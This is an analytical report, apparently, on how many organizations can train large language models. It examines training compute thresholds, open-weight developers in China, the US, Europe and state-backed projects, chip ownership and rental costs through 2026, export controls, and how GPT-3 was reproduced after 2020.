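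Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, could pay for training out of its existing business. In April 2025 it released its first open large language model, MiMo-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 25 trillion tokens, using about 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that MiMo-V2.5-Pro used nearly seven times as much compute a year later.

Zhipu and MiniMax each raised more than $500 million by going public in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax had been training its own models since before 2025. In June 2026, its M3 tied with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the best open-weight model on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs the index. Going public gave both companies access to stock-market investors, which Inflection and Adept never had. These investors also expect revenue, and the listings don't guarantee that either company can pay for a training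 run ten times larger.

In the United States, most of the newcomers plan to compete with Chinese open-weight models. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* describes how Arcee AI, a small Silicon Valley company, bet much of its remaining cash on a single pre-training run in late 2025, when a failed run might have ended the company. The 33-day run produced Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. Arcee put the cost of the whole project at about $20 million.

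Other American newcomers have far more money. Reflection AI has raised more than $2 billion but had not released its first open model when Mint reported on it. Poolside released a new version of its Laguna models in July 2026, the same month that Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, released its first open-weight model, Inkling. NVIDIA has invested in all three. It profits when more organizations train models, since most of them use its chips, so it may keep some of these companies in business longer than their own sales would. But Mint found that other investors were reluctant and that Chinese open models still performed better.

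Mistral is the only European company on Epoch AI's list. It trained Mistral Large 3 from scratch on 3,000 H200 chips and released it in December 2025, three months after a €1.7 billion funding round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. Mistral Large 4 followed in October 2026. Mistral has kept training large models, unlike Aleph Alpha, which stopped, but it has fallen far behind the leaders (see its scores below).

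### State-backed projects

Governments have paid for training that private investors would not fund, usually because they want a model that works well in the national language and that no foreign company can withdraw. In August 2025, South Korea's science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver, LG, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI, and offered them chips, data and help with hiring. The ministry planned to eliminate teams in regular reviews until two remained.

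The rules required each team to train its own model from scratch. Naver's entry used the weights of a vision encoder, the part of a model that turns images into numbers, from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver argued that the encoder was a standard component and that the core of the model was its own. In January 2026 the ministry disagreed and eliminated Naver, along with NC AI, whose scores were too low. Under a looser definition, the same model would have qualified Naver as a developer.

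India's government gave the start-up Sarvam access to 4,096 H100 chips in 2025. Sarvam's first larger model after that, Sarvam-M, was adapted from Mistral's open-weight Mistral Small. In February 2026 the company presented two models it had trained from scratch, the larger with 105 billion parameters.

Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, trained Falcon 180B from scratch in 2023 with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which made it one of the largest open models of its time. In September 2025, MBZUAI, a state-funded university in the same city, released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Within months the university had trained its own 70-billion-parameter base model, K2-V2, and rebuilt K2 Think on it.

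In Europe, two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre trained Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a public supercomputer. They released it in September 2025 and documented its training data. The EU's main effort, OpenEuroLLM, brings together about twenty universities, companies and computing centres and has a budget of €37.4 million, roughly one-fiftieth of what Reflection AI has raised.

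Many of these organizations publish enough to apply the 6 × N × D formula directly:

| Developer | Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| Swiss universities | Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| MBZUAI | K2-V2 | 70 billion | 12 trillion | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
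| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2-Flash | 15 billion | 27 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| LG | K-EXAONE | 23 billion | 11 trillion | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| Upstage | Solar Open 100B | 12 billion | 19.7 trillion | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| Arcee | Trinity Large | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 |

All eight runs are below 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4's training run, the largest known, used 70 to 400 times as much compute as each of them, so none is close to frontier-scale. The number of organizations that can train a competent model from scratch has clearly grown since 2023, but most of the documented growth is between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP and is not included in the counts that lawmakers use. Developers that disclose their figures tend to have smaller runs, and newer models such as Kimi K3 may well have used more than 10^25 FLOP.

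The Swiss project used more than twice as much compute as Moonshot, but Moonshot's Kimi K2 was much stronger on most tests. The Swiss team used only data it considered legally safe, and it had less experience with post-training. Public funding can pay for a training run of this size, but no publicly funded project has so far become one of the leading developers.

### Companies that build on another developer's model

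Character.AI, 01.AI and Baichuan moved from training their own models towards adapting other organizations' models, while Sarvam and MBZUAI moved from adaptation towards training their own. At any given time, some organizations with training expertise therefore have no large model trained from scratch. How to count them matters more as adaptation becomes more expensive.

Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, is the hardest case to classify. It released Composer 2 in March 2026 and, after users found signs of another model underneath, confirmed that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, said that only about a quarter of the compute used for the final model came from that base and the rest from Cursor's own training. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If that was a quarter of the total, the final model took about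 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, including 1.7 × 10^25 from Cursor's own training.

On those figures, Cursor would have used more training compute on its adaptation than Huawei used to train Pangu Ultra from scratch, and far more than the European Commission's one-third threshold for modified models. The estimate is uncertain because Cursor has not published how it measured the compute. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, and much of the compute goes into generating those attempts. Developers may differ on whether to count it.

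Counting only organizations that train models from scratch excludes Cursor and keeps the total at thirteen. Including companies whose own training used more than a third as much compute as the base model's training would add Cursor and perhaps a few others that have not disclosed enough to tell. Including every organization that fine-tunes an open-weight model would bring the total into the thousands.

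The middle definition is the most informative for judging how many organizations have the skills and hardware for large-scale training, but it is less suitable for judging how many could continue independently. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its index in October 2026, Moonshot had not yet released the weights of its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46. The best models that anyone could download scored 32. A company that depends on open weights would have had to start from a model scoring 14 points lower or wait for Moonshot to release the weights.

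### How far active developers are from the best model

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index can show which active developers are near the frontier in capability, regardless of how much compute they used. According to its methodology page, the index combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The tests are mostly in English, which puts a model built mainly for Korean or Hindi at a disadvantage.

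Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. Raschka (2026), in *aa intelligence index*, keeps the versions separate in his gallery of model designs because a new version can change a model's score even if the model hasn't changed. The gap between the best model and the best open-weight model was 3 points on version 4.3 and 12 points on version 5, which uses harder tests. The update would therefore have changed a count of developers within ten points of the leader, even if none had trained a new model.

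A model's effort setting matters almost as much. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 on version 5 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, when it uses much less computing on each task. That 23-point difference is larger than the gap between Anthropic and Moonshot in the table below. A single total can also hide large differences between categories. Mistral Large 4 scores 26 overall, but in Raschka's breakdown it scores 40.6 in knowledge work and 13.0 in science. Kimi K3.1 Pro, well behind the leaders overall, had the best result of any model on one of the coding tests when version 5 came out.

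Rankings near the top change quickly. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Google seventh among laboratories, behind Moonshot and Zhipu, on an older version of the index. Gemini 4 Carbon put Google first on 28 October, and within weeks Anthropic and OpenAI both overtook it. Google had the resources to train a leading model throughout this period, so its low rank in September was due to release timing.

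The table uses scores published between 27 October and 23 November 2026 on versions 5 and 5.0.1 of the index. Anthropic's figure comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. For OpenAI, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a gain of 5 points over GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 57. The figures for Baidu and for InclusionAI, the AI laboratory of the Chinese payments company Ant Group, come from a third-party copy of the index, LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*.

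The index scores for Meta, xAI and Alibaba are ranges inferred from two other results. Artificial Analysis also scores models by professional field, such as law and engineering. In early November, Meta's Muse Wonder Full matched or beat Kimi K3.1 Pro in all six fields. It cannot have scored above 50 on the index in October, because only Anthropic and OpenAI had models above 50 then. Grok 4.7 and Qwen3.8 Max scored below Kimi in every field and mostly above DeepSeek's and Zhipu's best models, which suggests index scores between 32 and 46.

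Three developers are within 5 points of the best model, and two more are probably within 20. Epoch AI estimates that eight of the thirteen developers in the table have trained models using more than 10^25 FLOP; the exceptions are Moonshot, DeepSeek, Baidu, InclusionAI and Thinking Machines. The table lists small or lightweight models for the last three, so it may understate what they can train. MiniMax, Xiaomi, ByteDance, NVIDIA and Amazon are also active but are missing from the table. MiniMax M3 scored 44 points in June on version 4.1 and would almost certainly score lower on version 5.

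| Developer | Model | Score, version 5 | Points behind the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 3 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 5 |
| Meta | Muse Wonder Full | 46–50 (inferred) | 15–19 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 19 |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 32–46 (inferred) | 19–33 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 Max | 32–46 (inferred) | 19–33 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | 33 |
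| Zhipu | GLM-5.3 | 32 | 33 |
| Baidu | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview | 31 | 34 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 4 | 26 | 39 |
| InclusionAI | Ling-3.2-air | 23 | 42 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling 2 Mini | 20 | 45 |

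## Who has the chips and money for a large training run

A developer whose models are far behind the best can still have the hardware for a large training run. Mistral Large 4 scores 39 points below the leader, but Mistral trained that model's predecessor on 3,000 H200 chips, which could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in just over three months.

### The size and cost of a run

The H100, the NVIDIA chip that most rental prices refer to, has a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% of that speed, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days:

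0.4 × 10^15 × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^21

A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore needs about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, and a run of 10^26 needs about 29,000. Doubling the number of chips halves the time, so the total chip-hours and the rent stay the same.

At $2 per chip-hour, the two runs would cost about $14 million and $140 million, but by late 2026 that rate was too low. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed rentals at neoclouds, cloud companies that specialize in AI chips, stood at $2.74 on 16 October. The median advertised price was $3.53. Westenberg's *Is Compute the New Oil?* reports that Amazon charged $5.97 for reserved H100s in October, up from $5.19 in August.

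| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for 100 days | Rent at $2.00 an hour | Rent at $2.74 | Rent at $5.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 2,900 | $14 million | $19 million | $41 million |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | $140 million | $190 million | $415 million |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 145,000 | $690 million | $950 million | $2.1 billion |

If the chips reach only 30% of their top speed, every figure for chips and rent rises by a third.

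A newcomer may also have to pay for much more than 100 days. Most large neoclouds prefer contracts of at least a year, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which put the price of a one-year H100 contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026. At that price, 2,900 chips cost about $60 million for the year and 29,000 cost about $600 million. The developer can use the other 265 days for experiments and post-training.

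By the same arithmetic, the final run of Arcee's Trinity Large needed about $2.5 million of H100 time at October prices. That is about an eighth of what Arcee said the whole project cost. Mixture-of-experts models like Trinity often run at a lower share of the chips' top speed, which probably explains some of the difference. At the same ratio, a first model above 10^25 FLOP would cost about $150 million, although some project costs don't grow with the size of the run.

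### Inventories of chips and clusters

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They searched company announcements, supercomputer rankings and Epoch AI's model database. To qualify, a system had to be on a single campus and have at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI system at the time. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so a new system needed about 2,000 similar chips. That many chips could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about 145 days.

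The speed of the ten leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year. About half of that growth came from using more chips and half from using faster ones. Each year, their power needs doubled and the cost of their hardware rose 1.9-fold.

Companies owned less than 40% of the total performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. Governments and universities owned most of the rest. The largest public system, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of the performance of Colossus. At 40% of its top speed, El Capitan could perform about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, so the American government owns a machine that could in principle pass the higher threshold, although it built the machine for other work.

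Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found only 10–20% of the world's capacity. They found about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. Their data are therefore better evidence of growth rates than of the number of owners.

Epoch AI starts from chip sales and divides them among buyers. NVIDIA has disclosed that four or five customers account for about half of its data-center revenue, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) describes using analysts' estimates and capital spending to help divide that half among them. Epoch converts every chip into H100-equivalents by comparing its top speed with an H100's.

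By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of that computing power, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 63% for early 2024. Google alone owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total, or the equivalent of about a million H100s.

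OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so chip ownership is a poor guide to who can train a model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much computing power five American developers use, whoever owns it. The last column of the table below shows the share of each developer's hardware that a 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share needed for 10^26 FLOP |
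|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.7% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 1.8% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.9% |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4.7% |

Any of the five could have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP with less than a twentieth of its hardware, so a shortage of chips cannot explain why Google and Meta are missing from the public count at that level.

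### How many organizations have enough

The five developers in the table have enough hardware for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Amazon and Microsoft do too, and NVIDIA probably does. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together own about 7 million H100-equivalents, but Oracle rents its chips out. A Chinese company would need about 3% of the country's known chips. Epoch AI does not divide the Chinese total among companies, but three to five of the largest, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, could plausibly have that much. A few start-ups, such as Reflection AI, could pay for such a run if they committed a large part of their funding to it. That makes fifteen organizations, give or take a few.

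Many more organizations are candidates for a run of 10^25 FLOP. They include the twelve developers, not counting Inflection, that have already passed this threshold. DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Amazon, Moonshot, the Swiss universities and MBZUAI have all completed runs of at least half that size, so they could pass it by using the same machines for up to twice as long. The 15,000 H100s used for Microsoft's MAI-1-preview could perform 10^25 FLOP in under three weeks, and Sarvam's 4,096 H100s would take about 71 days. Cursor may already have used more than 10^25 FLOP on Composer 2, and MiniMax and Reflection AI have the money for a run of this size.

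These add up to 23 organizations. The true number is probably at least twice as high, because this count includes no national laboratories, hardly any cloud companies and few of the large corporations that could easily afford $19 million in rent. A range of 40 to 100 is reasonable, but the upper end is a guess. The world's supply of chips does not limit the number, since even without China and the five largest American companies, the remaining owners hold nearly 5 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 1,600 runs of this size at once.

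These estimates could be too low or too high because the inventories have gaps. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves out smuggled chips and the foreign cloud capacity that Chinese companies rent, and it groups many smaller owners under "Other". Epoch's data on use do not yet cover any Chinese developer. The estimates could therefore miss organizations with enough hardware. But some chips sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Many of those chips were serving customers, and some clusters lack the fast connections that a large training run needs.

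### Why more can pass a threshold while few keep up

A fixed amount of compute usually gets cheaper over time, while the largest training run gets more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which makes a run of 10^25 FLOP roughly a quarter cheaper. Cottier and others, cited by Pilz and colleagues, estimate that the cost of training the leading models has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The cost of the leading computing systems has grown more slowly, at 1.9-fold a year, partly because the cost of training also reflects longer runs and rising staff costs.

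If an organization multiplies its training budget by g each year, the number of fixed-size runs it can afford grows by a factor of 1.3 × g a year, and its budget relative to the leaders' changes by a factor of g / 2.4. An organization that doubles its budget every year can afford 2.6 times as many runs of 10^25 FLOP as the year before, but its budget falls 17% a year relative to the leaders'. If it started with the same budget as the leaders, after five years it could afford more than a hundred times as many of these runs as at the start, but its budget would be 40% of theirs. If it instead kept its budget constant, after three years it would be spending one-fourteenth as much as the leaders.

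Public supercomputers show the same pattern. The performance of the leading government and university systems grew 1.9-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025, so they could handle much larger training runs. But the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year, and the top public system fell from first place to about a fifth of the leader's performance.

At fivefold yearly growth, training runs would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026. A run of that size would need about 720,000 H100s for 100 days, and renting them would cost $4.8 billion at October prices. The largest data center that Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and cost $35 billion. Four of the five developers in the table had more computing power than that in December 2025, but it was spread across all their sites and shared by all their work.

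A tenth of OpenAI's hardware at that time could have performed about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, slightly more than Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year. If it grew as fast in 2026, a tenth of the hardware OpenAI had at the end of the year could perform about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. OpenAI could therefore physically keep up with the fivefold trend, perhaps a few months late, but very few other organizations could.

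The frontier-relative cut-off would rise too. A developer needs about 14,500 H100s for 100 days to come within a factor of ten of the largest run if that run is Grok 4, and about 72,000 if it is 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Sarvam and Mistral could pass 10^25 FLOP with the clusters described above, but neither cluster is large enough to reach even the lower frontier-relative cut-off.

Reaching a fixed compute threshold does not always become cheaper over time. Rents for H100s rose 35% between January and October 2026, and rents for the newer H200s and B200s more than doubled, according to Andreessen Horowitz figures in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. A budget that covered 10^25 FLOP on H100s in January covered only about 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP in October. Rising rents probably priced out some small developers.

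### Renting chips in a shortage

Cloud rental greatly reduces the money a newcomer needs at the start. The hardware for Colossus cost about $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip. At that price, 2,900 chips would cost about $100 million, five times the cost of renting them for a 100-day run, and the buyer would still need a building and a power supply. Rental also lets developers use each other's hardware. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of its original Colossus data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, a direct competitor.

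This advantage shrinks when chips are scarce. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found it hard to rent even 64 H100s or H200s. Half the providers it asked had sold out, and customers had already booked all the chips due to come online until August or September. The price of memory had risen several-fold, which made servers more expensive and led some operators to delay new clusters. The largest developers were signing four- or five-year contracts for tens of thousands of chips, and renewing their leases on older chips that smaller companies might otherwise have rented.

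Suppliers could also ask for payment in advance. IREN, a neocloud, told investors in November 2026 that one customer had prepaid about 90% of the cost of the chips for a five-year contract, according to Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*. On such terms, renting chips takes almost as much initial capital as buying them. IREN also rented H100s to a leading AI developer at twice the original price.

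Start-ups have begun to use brokers such as Ornn, which finds them short-term contracts with neoclouds and data centers. Exchanges plan to offer futures that would let developers fix the price of computing in advance, but Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that regulators had not approved any by November 2026.

Much of the competition for chips comes from the leading developers' spending. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and a run of 10^26 FLOP at October prices would cost less than half a percent of that. Anthropic committed about $45 billion to the neocloud Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda during the year, according to IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026). These contracts help neoclouds borrow to build more capacity, but that capacity goes first to the customer that signed. If lenders pull back, the neoclouds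 may be unable to build it. A fall in demand might help newcomers, because neoclouds with idle chips and debts to repay would have to cut their prices.

Power shortages mostly affect the leaders. Colossus used about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, 2,900 chips need about 4 megawatts and 29,000 need about 44, while New Carlisle has a capacity of about 1,100 megawatts. A new developer can therefore fit its first large run into a small part of an existing data center, but a company trying to match the largest runs may have to wait for new power plants or grid connections.

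### Export controls

American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, and have contributed to China's small share of the world's chips. But a million H100-equivalents are enough for about 34 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP, so the controls cannot prevent Chinese developers as a group from passing either fixed threshold. A run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP would take more than 70% of China's known chips for 100 days, so the controls are a much bigger obstacle to matching the leaders than to passing the thresholds.

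Export controls also raise the cost of legal hardware. In October 2026, a provider in eastern China quoted 14.58 yuan (roughly $2) per chip-hour for a five-year lease on H100s, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. The controls had banned sales of the H100 to China for years, so such offers show that some chips get past them. The H20, a weaker chip that NVIDIA designed to comply with the controls, rented for 7.47 yuan an hour in Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000*. That is about half the H100's price, but the H20 has only about 15% of the H100's top speed, so it costs more than three times as much per operation.

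Chinese companies have also gotten around the controls by renting chips abroad. In November 2026 the United States began to require licenses for shipments of advanced chips to four Southeast Asian countries, and announced that it would restrict Chinese companies' remote access to such chips worldwide. Data centers in the region that had expected Chinese customers began offering their capacity to American ones, as The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* describes. The rent for a B300, one of NVIDIA's newest chips, fell by 7% in about a month, to $7.19 an hour. The restrictions can therefore make a large run harder for Chinese developers and slightly cheaper for American ones.

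### Compute for experiments and reinforcement learning

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and serving users in 2025. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other work rather than final training runs. If the final run takes a quarter of a developer's research compute, renting all the research compute for a 10^25 FLOP model costs about $76 million, compared with $19 million for the final run alone. Newcomers can avoid some of the extra cost by copying published methods.

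Reinforcement learning also adds to the total, but its chips don't need to be as closely connected. Pre-training requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, whereas in reinforcement learning, separate groups of chips can generate attempts at a task and send them to the chips that update the model. This makes it easier for a developer to combine several smaller clusters. The H20 is also better suited to generating text than to pre-training, because it has fast memory but low computing speed. As developers use a larger share of their compute for reinforcement learning, a lack of the fastest chips may hold Chinese companies back somewhat less, although they still need a strong pre-trained model to start from.

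## How GPT-3 was reproduced

Estimates of chips and money show which organizations could train a large model, but not which will or how soon. The best early evidence on that is what happened after OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train, roughly a thirtieth of the EU's threshold. Within a little over two years, ten other developers or partnerships had trained models of similar scale.

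GPT-3 was the first frontier model whose spread anyone traced in detail. Ben Cottier, who later moved to Epoch AI, did so in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He spent about 500 hours on it, mostly in 2022, and consulted some 30 experts. The case is now historical, because a model of GPT-3's quality is cheap to train and the leading developers spend far more and publish far less than they did in 2020.

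### Thirteen models in about two years

Cottier defined a GPT-3-like model as a dense language model trained to predict text using at least 10^23 FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's compute. He used this threshold as a rough proxy for capability. He reserved "replication" for a model with the same architecture, trained from scratch, that scored within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks.

He studied nine models closely, including GPT-3 itself and two that turned out to be too weak to meet his definition. A wider survey, up to September 2022, found twelve GPT-3-like models besides the original:

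| Model | Developer | Made public |
|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | May 2021 |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | August 2021 |
| LaMDA-PT | Google | September 2021 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | October 2021 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | October 2021 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | December 2021 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 |
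| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu | August 2022 |

Models that passed the compute threshold were not always as capable as GPT-3. Cottier judged Gopher, Chinchilla, Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM to be better than GPT-3, and GLM-130B probably better. But he thought LaMDA-PT was probably worse, and gave HyperCLOVA a 50% chance of being as good. Parameter count was an even poorer guide to capability. PanGu-α, from Huawei and several Chinese research institutions, had more than 200 billion parameters but used about a sixth of GPT-3's compute, and was clearly weaker.

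DeepMind was the fastest. It finished training Gopher in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not publish it for another year, so the lag between publications was 19 months. DeepMind had started to scale up its language models before GPT-3 appeared, so a developer starting from nothing could expect to take longer than seven months. Google took an estimated 18 months to surpass GPT-3.

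Meta took 23 months to produce OPT-175B, which Cottier counted as the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 that he knew of. *OPT* (2022) described the model as comparable to GPT-3. Its accuracy was about 2% lower on average across 14 benchmarks, which only just met Cottier's definition of replication. But people who used both models complained that OPT was much worse in practice, and Cottier later wrote that he probably should not have counted it as a success. The 23 months is therefore a better estimate of how long Meta needed to train a model of GPT-3's size than of how long it needed to match GPT-3.

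### What the developers spent

Cottier made detailed estimates for GPT-3 and OPT-175B, with 90% confidence intervals for the costs:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
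| Project length | 92 days | 78 days |

Most of the sevenfold drop in the cost of the final run came from faster chips and more efficient use of them. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on NVIDIA V100s, which have a top speed of 125 trillion operations per second, and reportedly achieved 21% of that speed. Meta used A100s, which have a top speed 2.5 times as high, and reportedly achieved 47% of it. Each A100 therefore did about 5.6 times as much work per hour as a V100, and by 2022 Google's cloud charged similar prices for the two chips.

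Less is known about the other developers' spending. BigScience, an open collaboration led by the company Hugging Face, received a computing grant worth about $3.4 million from French state agencies for BLOOM. Even a few million dollars was a large expense for AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up that had raised only $34.5 million before it announced Jurassic-1-Jumbo, but a minor one for Naver, which had assets of about $13 billion. Cottier estimates that an average project spent about $1.7 million on salaries and 16 times as much on compute, though the ratio could be anywhere from 3 to 81.

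### Why some developers succeeded and others did not

Cottier concluded that the main obstacle to reproducing GPT-3 was the compute required, followed by a lack of skilled staff. He was 85% confident that every GPT-3-like model publicly known by then came from a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million in capital, or from such a company working with a university or state body.

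He also built a simple model of how skill and money can replace each other. It amounts to this formula for the total compute budget:

B = K × Q × c × D / U

Q is the number of operations in the final run, and c is the list price of one operation on a rented chip at top speed. K is the ratio of all the project's compute to the final run's compute, D is the fraction of the list price that the developer pays, and U is the share of top speed that the chips achieve. For GPT-3's compute at 2022 prices, Q × c is about $0.82 million.

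A top laboratory might own its chips (D = 0.3), run them at half their top speed (U = 0.5) and need only as much compute for experiments as for the final run (K = 2). It would need about $1 million. A small team with some experience of billion-parameter models might get a modest discount (D = 0.63), reach 30% of top speed (U = 0.3) and use five times the compute of the final run in total (K = 5). It would need about $8.6 million. The formula treats these factors as independent, which they are not, but it explains why Google could afford a model that a university could not.

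EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, shows how much skilled people could do while spending essentially no money of their own. It tried to reproduce GPT-3 on chips lent by the cloud company CoreWeave, and two people did most of the work. The resulting model, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in February 2022. It had 20 billion parameters, used between a sixth and a third of GPT-3's compute, and was clearly weaker than GPT-3. Sponsorship also helped BLOOM, GLM-130B and ERNIE 3.0 Titan, whose developers had more computing power.

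DeepMind and Google had enough money and staff to train a model like GPT-3, but according to Cottier, they had not realized how useful it would be or how predictably language models improved with scale. They learned this from the publicity around GPT-3. His best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 brought their own work forward by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

Published methods helped other developers less than the publicity about GPT-3 did. Every developer in the case studies disclosed its architecture, training process and hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training, such as how strongly each batch of text changes the model. Cottier estimated that knowing these settings saved 8% of the total compute needed to reproduce a model. He thought that if OpenAI had also released its training code, EleutherAI would have finished two months earlier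 but Meta only two weeks earlier, because Meta had more engineers who could write their own code. Free software partly made up for the unreleased code. EleutherAI, Meta, AI21 Labs and BigScience all used Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, which split a training run across many chips.

Open-weight releases came too late to help anyone train the early GPT-3-like models, since none of the nine that preceded OPT-175B had widely available weights. Meta offered OPT's weights to approved researchers in May 2022, and BigScience released BLOOM's to everyone. Afterward, the number of organizations able to train a GPT-3-like model had barely changed, but Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of people could run one themselves. Generating 150 million English words with BLOOM cost about $240 in compute, compared with $4,000 through OpenAI's paid online service.

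### How the price fell

A widely quoted 2020 estimate was that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud compute. The run took about 3.3 million V100-hours at the reported 21% of the chips' top speed, so $4.6 million implies a price of about $1.40 an hour. That price was low for the time, which is one reason Cottier's figure of $12 million is higher.

In March 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. It gave a formula for a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

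L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

D is the number of training tokens and N is the number of parameters. With GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the second term is 0.06 and the third is 0.25, so the limited training data added about four times as much to the loss as the limited model size. A model with 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens has almost the same total loss, about 2.00, but needs 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of GPT-3's compute. Cottier estimated that this smaller run would cost about $960,000 on rented chips at list price, or $290,000 for a developer that owned its chips.

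MosaicML, a start-up that sold training services and later became part of the software company Databricks, soon advertised a similar price. In *Mosaic LLMs*, Venigalla and Li offered GPT-3 quality for less than $500,000, about a tenth of the 2020 estimate. The company had an obvious interest in a low figure, but this one was plausible. A100s running at half their top speed would need about 187,000 chip-hours for the smaller run, and $500,000 would pay for that at $2.67 per chip-hour.

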